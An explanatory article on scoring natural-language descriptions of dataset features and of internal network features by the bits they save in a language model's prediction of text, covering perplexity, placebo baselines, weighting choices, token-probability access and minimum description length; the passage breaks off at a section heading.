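# Scoring natural-language features by how much they lower a language model's perplexity

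## What does it mean to judge a feature by how well a model can reconstruct the data?

A language model can read a collection of texts and write short statements about them in plain English, such as "is a review of a book" or "uses a first-person perspective". Each statement is a feature, which is either true or false of a given text. Researchers use features to find out what a large dataset contains, and similar statements to explain what happens inside a neural network. One way to judge a feature is to give it to a language model and measure how much better the model then predicts the text.

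A score is needed because features are easy to propose but hard to choose among. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each text in a dataset with five others picked at random and write five features that set it apart. For their datasets of 500 and 1,000 texts, this produced 2,500 and 5,000 candidates. Many repeat each other in different words, and a candidate can be true of every text but give a reader almost no information.

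Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face the same glut on a larger scale. A network contains units that are active only on some texts, and a language model can read those texts and propose what they have in common. A network can have millions of these units, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) consider too many for people to interpret one by one in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In a July 2024 post on an earlier stage of that project, the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million units in GPT-2, a small older model, would cost about $1,300 with an open-weight model, compared with about $200,000 with previous methods. For a comparison in the same post, models explained 350 units and one researcher worked through 35 by hand.

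Nobody can tell from an explanation alone whether it is right. EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad because it also covers many texts on which the unit is inactive, while "the word *stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". Both sound sensible to someone who has seen only a few examples.

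The idea behind the score is that a good description makes a text easier to predict. A reader who knows that the next page is a book review will expect words like "author" and "chapter", and will guess more of the page correctly than a reader who doesn't. A language model's predictions also depend on the preceding text, and they are probabilities, so a researcher can measure how much a description helps by having the model predict the same text with and without it. An informative description improves the prediction, an empty one has little effect, and a misleading one can make it worse.

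### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a model that continues the phrase "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy splits into 27 tokens.

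Surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit. A token the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0. In the textbook's example, "all" would have a surprisal of about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the surprisal of the text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

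The sum grows with the length of the text. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, a model will inevitably give *War and Peace* a much smaller probability than *The Little Prince*, simply because it is longer. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of tokens removes this effect. Perplexity is two to the power of the resulting average:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}$$

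Here N is the number of tokens and P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave the i-th token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means the model gave probability 1 to every token that occurred. If it gave probability zero to any of them, its perplexity is infinite. A model that spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, and any useful model has to score lower than that.

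A text of four tokens is enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose that the model reads it once without a description and once with one, and gives its tokens these probabilities:

| | Probability without description | Bits | Probability with description | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Token 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Token 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
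| Total | 1/256 | 8 | 1/64 | 6 |
| Average per token | | 2 | | 1.5 |
| Perplexity | | 4 | | 2.83 |

Without the description, encoding the text takes 8 bits, or 2 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 2² = 4. With the description, it takes 6 bits, or 1.5 per token, and the perplexity falls to about 2.83. This 2-bit reduction means that the description makes the text as a whole four times as probable.

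All of the reduction in bits comes from the second and third tokens. A description can only help where the model was unsure and the description bears on the choice. In a real text, the word "of" after "in front" takes almost no bits to encode with or without a description. A reviewer's choice between "novel" and "blender" takes many bits without one, and the description "is a review of a book" reduces that number.

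Researchers normally use perplexity to compare models on the same text, where a lower perplexity means better prediction. To judge a description, they keep both the text and the model fixed and change only the words placed before the text. Any difference in perplexity must then come from those words, which makes the comparison easier to interpret than a single perplexity. Perplexity depends heavily on the text under test, according to *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for non-specialists. A high value can result from a poorly trained model or from a corpus with a very varied vocabulary, according to *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (2026).

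### The model reads the text and writes nothing

To judge reconstruction, the researcher gives the model a description followed by the real text, and records the probability the model assigns to each real token at the point where it occurs. The model does not generate any text, although the word "reconstruct" suggests that it does. Bravansky and colleagues use "reconstruction" in this sense and measure its quality by perplexity.

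The procedure resembles the Shannon game, a guessing game from the late 1940s named after the computer scientist Claude Shannon. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word. After each wrong guess, the guesser learns the correct word, then guesses the next one with the correct text so far in view. The language model is in the guesser's position. However badly it predicted a token, the real token joins the context for the next prediction. When a model generates text, by contrast, it draws each token from its own probabilities and continues from there, so one unlikely draw can change the rest of the text.

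The perplexity calculation excludes the description's tokens. *Testing Cross-Lingual Text Comprehension In LLMs Using Next Sentence Prediction* (2025) gives a simple example of the technique in English, Swahili and Hausa. The model read a passage and a candidate next sentence as one sequence, and the researchers measured the surprisal of only the candidate sentence. Perplexity generally rose as the wrong candidates became more distant from the passage. The passages were ordinary text rather than descriptions, but the score relies on the same behaviour, since a relevant context makes the text after it easier to predict.

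Having the model generate the text would be a poor test of a description. At 1.5 bits per token, the average with the description in the table, a model that writes freely has a chance of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or about one in 10⁴⁵, of producing a particular 100-token text, so good and bad descriptions would both fail. The test could accept similar texts, but then somebody would have to decide what counts as similar. Using the probabilities the model assigns to the original text gives every description a graded score without that decision.

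The method requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to its input text. Paulo and colleagues note, when discussing a different scoring method, that the providers of the leading closed models do not share these probabilities. Both they and Bravansky and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, as the scorer model (the model whose predictions they measured).

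### Features of a dataset and features inside a network

The literature uses the word "feature" in two senses. Bravansky and colleagues use it for a yes-or-no statement about a text, such as that it "implies a misunderstanding", and a language model decides whether the statement holds for each text. Several features can be true of the same text, whereas in clustering each text usually belongs to a single group. Paulo and colleagues use the word for a unit or direction inside a network that is active on some texts and not on others. The term "internal feature" refers to this second sense. An internal feature has no description in words until someone supplies an explanation.

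Most of the internal features that researchers now try to explain come from sparse autoencoders. As a language model processes a text, each hidden layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Single units are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations as a weighted combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is an internal feature, and in the work of Paulo and colleagues fewer than 60 are active at a time. The entries have no labels when training ends. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that these are added later, by inspection.

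The dictionaries are large. For Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, Paulo and colleagues list autoencoders with about 131,000 internal features for each of 42 layers, or about 5.5 million in total. Their system explained one feature as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". This explanation looks much like a feature of a dataset, and a researcher can place it in front of a text in the same way.

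The researchers want to know different things, however. Bravansky and colleagues ask whether a feature such as "is a review of a book", which anyone can check by reading a text, deserves a place among thousands of others, so they look for features that lower the average perplexity of a whole dataset. Paulo and colleagues start with an internal feature that is already known to be active on some texts and inactive on others. They ask whether an explanation fits only the texts that activate the feature, so they check whether it helps more on those texts than on the rest.

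### Other ways to judge a statement

A person or a model could instead rate the statement, but the rating would measure how convincing the statement seems to the rater rather than how it affects the prediction of actual text. Ratings by people are also slow to collect. Paulo and colleagues had people grade explanations on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text up to a full description of the active tokens, but these grades covered only 81 explanations out of millions.

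A stricter test is whether the statement predicts a label, which requires texts that have already been labelled. *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting* (2022) introduced an early method of this type, iPrompt. It starts from pairs of inputs and outputs and searches for a fluent instruction that raises the log-probability a model assigns to the data. If the inputs were pairs of numbers and the outputs their sums, an instruction to add the numbers should rank highest. The score for features also ranks by probability, but it doesn't use input-output pairs because the model has to predict the text itself. According to Bravansky and colleagues, earlier supervised methods for finding features need either labelled data or a reference distribution (a second body of texts to contrast with the first), and their method needs neither.

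The main attraction of the score is that nobody has to write down in advance what a correct description would look like. The score checks the model's predictions against the text itself, so a text of 300 tokens provides 300 tests. For internal features, a record of which texts activated them takes the place of labels, and running the network produces that record.

Doing without labels also lets a researcher find more kinds of features. If shop staff have sorted a set of reviews by product type, a test against their labels will give credit to "is about a book" but little or none to "is sarcastic", even if half the reviews are sarcastic. Both features can save bits under the reconstruction score, because both affect which words come next. However, the score will also give credit to a feature that changes the wording of many texts in a way that no reader cares about.

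## How is the score computed, and which choices change the result?

A researcher scores a description in five steps:

1. Build a prompt that contains the description, usually with an instruction that tells the model what kind of text comes next.
2. Append the real text.
3. Run the model over the whole sequence and add up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens, leaving out the prompt's.
4. Repeat this with a comparison prompt, which has either no description or a placebo description (a fixed, uninformative text).
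5. Subtract the second sum from the first.

The result is the number of bits saved:

$$S(x; d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\log_2 P(x_i \mid d, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) - \log_2 P(x_i \mid b, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big]$$

Here x is a text of n tokens, d is the prompt with the description, and b is the comparison prompt. In the four-token example above, S is 8 − 6 = 2 bits. A negative S means the model predicted the text worse with the description than without it. Most software returns natural logarithms, and dividing them by 0.693 (ln 2) converts them to bits.

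Some tokenizers merge the last character of the prompt with the first characters of the text, so the researcher has to check that the text splits into the same tokens in both runs. If the comparison prompt is empty, the model also needs a start marker, because otherwise it has nothing to predict the first token from.

For a dataset D, the researcher adds up the bits saved on each text:

$$S(D) = \sum_{x \in D} S(x; d(x))$$

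The description d(x) can differ from text to text. Bravansky and colleagues list only the features that are true of a text, one per line, under a fixed instruction. When they test a new feature, only the prompts for texts with that feature change, so they reuse the stored log-probabilities for the other texts. Without this reuse, testing 500 candidates on 500 texts would take 250,000 runs of the model. A feature true of 5% of the texts, the lowest share they accept, needs 25 runs instead of 500.

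The method also picks features one at a time, scoring each candidate by how much it lowers perplexity when added to a prompt that already lists the features chosen so far. Once "is a review of a book" is on the list, "discusses a novel" is scored only on the further reduction it brings. The paper's pseudocode has its inequality signs reversed and, taken literally, would choose the features that raise perplexity the most, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the paper's text instead.

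### An empty prompt or a placebo

Almost any English sentence placed before an English text makes the text slightly easier to predict, because the model can then expect English. If the comparison prompt is empty, the description's score includes this effect as well as the effect of its content. Suppose a text takes 400 bits with nothing before it, 385 after an uninformative sentence and 370 after the real description. The description saves 30 bits compared with the empty prompt but only 15 compared with the uninformative sentence, and only those 15 bits come from its content.

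Paulo and colleagues replace the explanation with the placebo "Various unrelated sentences" in an otherwise identical prompt. This control is imperfect because it has only three words, while many of the real explanations are a full sentence long. Because it describes the text as unrelated sentences, it may also make the scorer model slightly worse at predicting a coherent text than it would be with no hint at all. The real explanation would then score too high.

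Bravansky and colleagues start from an empty list of features, so their first feature competes with a list that has nothing on it.

The comparison prompt doesn't affect the ranking of several descriptions of the same text, because the same number is subtracted from every score. It does matter when the descriptions apply to different texts. Suppose that adding any sentence to the prompt saves 15 bits per text. Measured against an empty prompt, a feature true of 400 texts would gain 6,000 bits regardless of its content, while a feature true of 25 texts would gain only 375, so common features would rank too high. The comparison prompt also matters for deciding whether a description helps at all, since a description with no useful content can score above zero against an empty prompt.

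### Which texts to count

In the method of Bravansky and colleagues, a feature has no effect on the texts it is false of, so its score depends on how common it is as well as on how much it lowers perplexity where it is true. A feature that is true of 5% of the texts and lowers the perplexity of each by 2 reduces the dataset average by 0.1. A feature that is true of every text has the same effect on the average if it lowers the perplexity of each by only 0.1.

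The prompts state only which features a text has. They never include statements such as "is not a review of a book", which could also give the model information. Bravansky and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

GPT-4o labeled which features were true of each text. It judged ten features per request and had to answer yes or no for each, even when it was uncertain. Each wrong "yes" puts a false statement in front of a text, so the feature's score partly measures the effect of that false statement.

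A score based only on texts that fit the description has another weakness, because it can't separate a specific description from one that would help with any text. This is why Paulo and colleagues also score each explanation on texts that don't activate the internal feature. The following invented numbers show how much difference this can make:

| | Bits saved on activating texts | Bits saved on other texts | Difference |
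|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation P | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Explanation Q | 8 | −3 | 11 |

P scores better on the activating texts alone, but it helps almost as much where the internal feature is inactive, so it is very little help in telling when the feature is active. Q makes the non-activating texts harder to predict, as a specific explanation should when it doesn't describe the text. Paulo and colleagues summarise the contrast as an AUROC, which is the chance that an explanation saves more bits on a random activating text than on a random non-activating one.

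The contrast between the two groups also removes some of the error from a poor comparison prompt. If putting any sentence at all in front of a text saves 15 bits, it does so in both groups, and the 15 bits cancel out. They cancel only partly if the groups differ in length or style, because an arbitrary sentence then has a different effect in each group.

### The scorer model and its prompt

The scorer model can be either a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to carry out requests. The two need different prompts.

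Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so the prompt has to look like a document in which matching text naturally follows a description. Their prompt opens with a line introducing a description of a feature and a list of examples that contain it. It then gives several completed cases, such as the description "Sentences containing digits forming a four-digit year" followed by snippets with dates in them. The model can pick up the pattern from these cases and apply it to the description being tested.

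Bravansky and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for most of their work, and they phrased the features as rules. In their study of replies that people had preferred, they instructed the model to reply to the last question while following a list of rules. Each feature was a line in that list, such as "The new response uses a first-person perspective". They put the real reply where the model's answer would normally go.

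That prompt also contained the question. If someone asks about a sick dog, words like "vet" are already likely in the reply, so a feature about the topic can lower perplexity only a little. A feature about the reply's tone or layout can lower it more. The same applies to their study of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Each prompt already stated the harmful request, so features could score well mainly by describing how the writer had disguised it. A feature's score therefore depends on the text shared by the prompts with and without it, and two studies with different fixed prompts can rank the same features differently.

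Because of its instruction tuning, Llama sometimes refused to produce the jailbreaks, so Bravansky and colleagues switched to Mistral 7B Instruct, another open-weight model. A tendency to refuse changes a model's probabilities even when it only reads a text. If a model puts 95% of its probability on opening with an apology, all other openings share the remaining 5%, and the first token of the real text has a surprisal of at least 4.3 bits. A feature such as "includes a call to bypass content policies" could make a refusal more likely and so score worse, even if it is true of the text.

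The source of the texts can also affect the score. In early experiments, Bravansky and colleagues found that Mistral predicted jailbreaks less well when it had written them, so they kept a dataset written by other models. This is surprising, because a model normally gives a fairly high probability to text it has generated.

The bits saved depend on the scorer model as well as on the text and the description. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) describes a similar difficulty in comparing languages. When a sentence has a higher surprisal than its translation, either it contains more information or the model for its language is worse. The paper suggests that imperfect models explain much of the difference. A low score for a description can likewise mean that the description is uninformative or that the scorer model could not use it. Small changes in wording and format can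 also introduce error into the score.

### Total bits, bits per token or perplexity

Long texts have more tokens on which a description can save bits, so they dominate a total. Bravansky and colleagues kept texts of between 100 and 10,000 characters in their tests on labelled datasets, which means that the longest text could count about 100 times as much as the shortest. Ordinary perplexity has the same problem when a researcher computes it over all the tokens of a dataset at once. To avoid this, they calculate the perplexity of each text separately and take the mean:

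$$\mathrm{PPL}(D \mid \phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{PPL}\big(x^{(j)} \mid \phi(x^{(j)})\big)$$

N is the number of texts, and φ(x) is the list of features that are true of text x. Length no longer affects a text's weight, but now its difficulty does. An invented example with two texts and two features shows the effect:

| | Perplexity of text A | Perplexity of text B | Mean perplexity | Mean bits saved per token |
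|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 10 | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| Feature F | 8 | 60 | 34 | 0.16 |
| Feature G | 10 | 57 | 33.5 | 0.04 |

Feature F lowers the perplexity of text A by a fifth, which saves 0.32 bits per token. Feature G lowers the perplexity of text B by only a twentieth, which saves 0.07 bits per token. But G gives the lower mean perplexity across the two texts, because it reduces the sum by 3 points and F reduces it by only 2.

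This happens because perplexity is an exponential of the average surprisal. Saving s bits per token multiplies a text's perplexity by 2⁻ˢ, so a text that starts at perplexity P falls by

$$P\,(1 - 2^{-s})$$

For a given saving in bits per token, the fall in perplexity is proportional to the starting perplexity, P. A 2-point fall requires saving 0.32 bits per token on text A but only 0.05 on text B. In a larger dataset, one text with a perplexity of 1,000 has about as much influence as 99 texts with a perplexity of 10 combined.

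A method that picks features by mean perplexity may pick them for a handful of odd texts, because the mean gives more weight to texts that are hard to predict. Many texts are hard for reasons that a short statement can't capture, such as typing errors, serial numbers or a few lines in another language. Short texts also tend to have a high perplexity, because a larger share of their tokens come near the start, where the model has little context. One could still defend the weighting on the grounds that a description has the most to explain in hard texts.

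Averaging the bits saved per token across texts avoids this. Each text still counts equally whatever its length, and the score involves no exponential, so F ranks above G. Taking the geometric mean of the perplexities is equivalent. That mean falls from 24.5 to 21.9 with F and to 23.9 with G.

Ranking by total bits saved can reverse the order again. If text A has 100 tokens and text B has 1,000, F saves about 32 bits and G about 74. G now ranks first because text B is longer.

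Scoring in bits per token also has a drawback, because it favors descriptions of short texts. A description mostly helps near the beginning of a text, since after a few sentences of a book review the model can infer from those sentences that the text is a book review. Suppose a description saves 20 bits in the first 50 tokens and nothing after that. It saves 0.4 bits per token on a 50-token text but only 0.04 on a 500-token text, although the total saving is the same. Scoring only the first 50 tokens of every text would remove this difference. If all texts have the same length, like the 32-token examples from which Paulo and colleagues generate their explanations, totals and per-token averages produce the same ranking.

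An average over a short text is also noisy. *Mirostat* (2020), which introduces a way to control perplexity during text generation, uses a text's average surprisal to estimate how well a model fits the text's source. The estimate relies on statistical regularities that only appear over long stretches of language, and one unusual name can shift it considerably in a 20-token text.

Per-token figures from different scorer models aren't directly comparable, because the models may split the text into tokens differently. If two models both assign a text a total surprisal of 54 bits, the figure is 2 bits per token for a model that splits it into 27 tokens and 3 for one that splits it into 18. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* compares translations by the surprisal of the whole sentence rather than per token.

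A single score doesn't show which words became easier to predict. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) measured the perplexity of whole sentences and, separately, the surprisal of particular target words. Bits saved is a sum over tokens, so a researcher can also break it down by token. If the feature "is a review of a book" saves most of its bits on "author" and "chapter", the score has a sensible explanation. If it saves most of them on a line break at the start of the text, the model has probably responded to the format of the prompt.

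### Access to token probabilities in 2026

Commercial APIs often return probabilities only for tokens the model wrote, or return none at all. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option in the company's chat API that returns the log-probability of each output token and up to five likely tokens for each position. The text a researcher wants to score is part of the input, so the option doesn't return its log-probabilities.

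*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* obtained its GPT-3 scores through OpenAI's interface, but OpenAI later restricted prompt probabilities to two older base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a list on a third-party website, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists their fine-tuned versions among the models OpenAI is withdrawing this year.

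Newer OpenAI models give less access to token probabilities. In the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user writes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have not returned them since o1-preview. Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got them from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but only for the output, and some requests for several alternatives per token failed with a server error. According to OpenAI's developer guide, users can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, or in GPT-6.1 Sol. These two models therefore probably return no token probabilities.

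A researcher could try to get around the restriction by asking the model for one token at a time and looking up the real next token in the list of alternatives. A 300-token text would take 600 requests for the two conditions. The list also contains only the most likely tokens, so it would often leave out the surprising ones, where a description can save the most bits.

In practice, the scorer has to be a model that the researcher can run on their own or rented hardware. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, has one setting that returns the probabilities of output tokens and another that returns those of prompt tokens. An answer on its forum, in *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, lists perplexity calculation among the uses of the prompt setting. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes a similar setting and another that returns the model's raw scores for the whole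 prompt, from which a researcher can calculate the probability of any token, however rare.

Closed models can still do the parts that only require written answers, as GPT-4o did for Bravansky and colleagues. However, a strong model may write a subtle description that a weaker scorer model can't use, and the description will get a low score. Open weights make the results easier to check later, because anyone who keeps a copy of the model can repeat the calculation, whereas a company can shut down its older closed models.

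## How is the score related to compression and description length?

The number of bits a feature saves is roughly how much its description shrinks the compressed text. If a language model gives a text the probability p, a compression program that uses the model can store the text in about −log₂ p bits, which is the text's surprisal. A description that lowers the surprisal by 30 bits therefore makes the compressed file about 30 bits shorter. However, decompressing the file requires the description, which also takes up space. Counting that space gives a stricter test than perplexity, because a feature then has to save more bits than its description takes to store.

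### From probabilities to file size

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can store a source's messages in fewer bits, on average, than the source's entropy, which is the average surprisal under the true probabilities. This limit exists because short bit strings are scarce. There are only two of 1 bit, four of 2 bits and about a thousand of 10 bits, so an efficient code uses the short ones for probable messages.

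Arithmetic coding comes very close to this limit. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes how it works with a language model. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token, divides that piece in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. Then it stores a binary number inside the final piece.

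The width of the final piece equals the probability of the text. In the earlier four-token example, the width shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and finally 1/64 with the description, and ends at 1/256 without it. A narrower piece takes more binary digits to specify, so the text takes about 6 digits with the description and 8 without it. Rounding adds less than 2 bits to the whole message, however long it is, according to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023).

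To decompress the file, the receiver runs the same model on the same prompt, divides the interval in the same way and finds which piece contains the stored number. That piece identifies the first token, which the model then uses to predict the second. The receiver's model has to reproduce the sender's probabilities exactly. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) warn in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that small numerical differences between machines can corrupt the rest of the message. Such differences barely matter to a researcher who only wants a score, because they don't need to decompress anything.

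Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors on the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B compressed it to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. The 8.3% excludes the model itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the model included, the compressed version is 140 times as large as the original, so compression saves space only if the receiver already has the model. The model's size doesn't affect comparisons between descriptions, because every description uses the same scorer model.

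Rinberg and colleagues measured how much knowing a text's topic improves compression. They sorted a large set of chats between people and language models into 50 topics and trained an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model to one kind of text, for each of ten topics. Mistral 7B Instruct alone compressed the test chats to 18% of their original size, calculated using the same number of bits for every token. It compressed them to 9% with the adapter for the right topic, and to 13% on average with an adapter for one of the other nine topics.

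Adapters trained on the wrong topic play the same role as a placebo description, though an adapter isn't a description. Of the 9 percentage points gained, 5 came from training on chats of any topic and 4 from training on the right one. Telling the receiver which of the ten adapters to use takes only 3.3 bits, while the right adapter saves around 270 bits on a 200-token chat, at about 15 bits per uncompressed token.

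### The two-part code

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed this kind of accounting into the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between explanations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the best explanation of some data as the one that takes the fewest total bits to write down the explanation and encode the data with its help. A longer explanation is therefore better only if it shortens the encoded data by more than the length it adds.

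The simplest way to count the total is a two-part code. In the account in *Theory as data compression* (2026), the message begins by telling the receiver which probability distribution to use and then gives the data, encoded with that distribution. For a dataset of texts and a list of features, the opening part consists of the features' wording and a record of which texts have which features:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{wording}} + L_{\text{marks}} + \sum_{x \in D} -\log_2 P(x \mid d(x))$$

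The sender states the wording of each feature once for the whole dataset. For each text, the sender also marks each feature yes or no, so that the receiver can rebuild the right prompt d(x). The sum is the code length of the texts themselves.

Selection by perplexity counts only the bits needed to encode the texts, not those needed to send each feature's wording and marks. The method of Bravansky and colleagues can therefore keep adding features, up to a preset number, as long as one of them lowers perplexity at all. A feature that saves 100 bits across the dataset counts as an improvement even if its wording and marks would take 200 bits to send.

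Including the marks in the description length helps guard against features with little benefit, even though the researcher isn't sending a file to anyone and wants the information in the marks. With thousands of candidates, some will lower perplexity slightly by chance, and including the length of the marks rules out most of these without anyone having to choose a threshold.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes two-part codes as generally suboptimal, meaning that shorter codes are available. It contrasts them with the prequential code, which predicts each item from the items already sent and never sends the explanation. A language model can do something similar when its input includes the earlier texts in a dataset before each new one. After ten book reviews, it will predict an eleventh even without a description of the dataset. This may compress the texts better than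 a list of features, but it doesn't produce a statement that a person can read.

### When does a feature pay for itself?

Suppose a dataset has 500 texts and a feature's wording is 12 tokens long. At an assumed 5 bits per token, encoding the wording takes 60 bits.

The cost of the marks depends on how common the feature is. If a share p of N texts has the feature, marking them takes about N·H(p) bits, where

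$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For a feature true of half the texts, H is 1, so the marks cost 500 bits. For a feature true of 5%, nearly every mark is a "no", which makes the list predictable, and the marks cost only about 143 bits. (The receiver also has to know how many texts have the feature. Sending that number would add at most 9 bits, which the calculation leaves out.)

The 5% feature takes about 203 bits to encode and can save bits only on its 25 texts, so it has to save about 8.1 bits on each to offset that. The 50% feature takes 560 bits but can save bits on 250 texts, so about 2.2 bits per text is enough.

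| Share of texts with the feature | Number of texts | Cost of marks (bits) | Total cost (bits) | Break-even saving per text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 143 | 203 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 100 | 361 | 421 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 560 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 60 | 0.12 |

A feature true of every text needs no marks, so it only has to save 0.12 bits per text to offset the bits needed to state it.

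Assuming 5 bits per token has a limited effect. At 10 bits per token, the wording would take 120 bits, and the break-even point would rise from 8.1 to 10.5 bits for the 5% feature and from 2.2 to 2.5 bits for the 50% feature. A researcher could also measure the wording's length in bits by having the scorer model predict it. The marks take more bits than the wording for all but the most common features.

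### The most a feature can save

Whether a feature can reach its break-even point depends on what the model expected before it saw the description. Let F be the statement that a text has the feature, and let q be the probability the model gave to F beforehand. If the model's probabilities were fully coherent, adding F to the prompt would change them according to Bayes's rule:

$$P(x \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid x)\,P(x)}{q}$$

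Dividing by P(x) and taking logarithms gives the number of bits saved on the text:

$$\log_2\frac{P(x \mid F)}{P(x)} = \log_2 P(F \mid x) - \log_2 q \;\le\; -\log_2 q$$

The inequality holds because P(F | x), the probability that a text has the feature given its content, can't exceed 1. A feature can therefore save at most −log₂ q bits on each text, and it saves that much when the text makes the feature certain. For example, a feature to which the model assigns a prior probability of 1/4 saves 2 bits on each text that clearly has it, whether the text is 50 tokens long or 5,000.

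Because of the ceiling, a feature can break even only if the model's expected frequency, q, is low enough. The 5% feature has to save 8.1 bits per text, which is only possible if q is below 2⁻⁸·¹, or about 0.4%. The limit is about 5% for the 20% feature, about 21% for the 50% feature, and 92% for a feature true of every text. Each feature has to be more common in the dataset than the model expected, and rare features have to be many times more common.

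Four invented features, each with a 12-token wording, show how this works for a set of 500 product reviews:

| Feature | Share of the dataset | Share the model expected | Most it can save (bits) | Cost (bits) | Best possible net saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is written in English | 100% | 95% | 37 | 60 | −23 |
| Is a review of a book | 50% | 5% | 1,080 | 560 | 520 |
| Mentions a refund | 5% | 2% | 141 | 203 | −62 |
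| Is addressed to the seller by name | 5% | 0.1% | 249 | 203 | 46 |

All four features are true and can save some bits on the texts, so a method that ignores the bits needed to state each feature could accept all of them. Only two can save more bits than it takes to state them. The statement that the reviews are in English is true of the whole dataset, but it saves almost no bits because the model already predicted English without it.

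The score is high for features that are common in the data but improbable under the model. A true statement scores zero if the model already assigned it probability 1, even if a person would put it first when describing the dataset. The expectation q also depends on the comparison prompt, so adding "is a product review" can leave the description length unchanged if the fixed instruction already includes it.

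The same reasoning applies to adding a feature to a list. Once the prompt contains "is a review of a book", the most that "discusses a novel" can save depends on the probability the model assigns to a book review being about a novel. If that probability is 40%, the second feature can save at most 1.3 bits per text. *Data Checklist* (2024) discusses a related measure, which counts only the information an input adds beyond the attributes the model already has.

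As the number of texts grows, the number of bits per text needed for the feature's wording shrinks towards zero, but each new text still needs its own mark. Even with unlimited data, the 5% feature has to save 5.7 bits on each text that has it, so q has to be below 1.9%. If the model expected the feature in 3% of texts, using it would never shorten the total description, although the feature is more common in the dataset than the model expected.

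Part of the reason is that the prompts never state that a feature is absent. If they did, the model would also save a little on the other 95% of the texts. With both kinds of statement, the greatest possible saving after paying for the marks is

$$N\left[p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is positive whenever p and q differ, so with enough texts, any difference between the dataset and the model's predictions would save enough bits to offset the 60 used for the wording. This would take about 7,200 texts for a feature true of 5% of texts and predicted in 3%.

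A description of a single text usually doesn't save more bits than it takes to encode, because the model's probability for the text already includes the possibility that it is, for example, a book review, weighted by the probability of that possibility. Delétang and colleagues give a general version of this point for the Solomonoff predictor, an idealised predictor that averages over all computer programs. It never does worse than any one of those programs by more than the number of bits needed to specify the program. Across a dataset, a feature can save more bits than its description takes, because the description is encoded once and used on many texts, and because the scorer model processes each text separately and can't learn what the texts have in common.

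### Prompting is not exact conditioning

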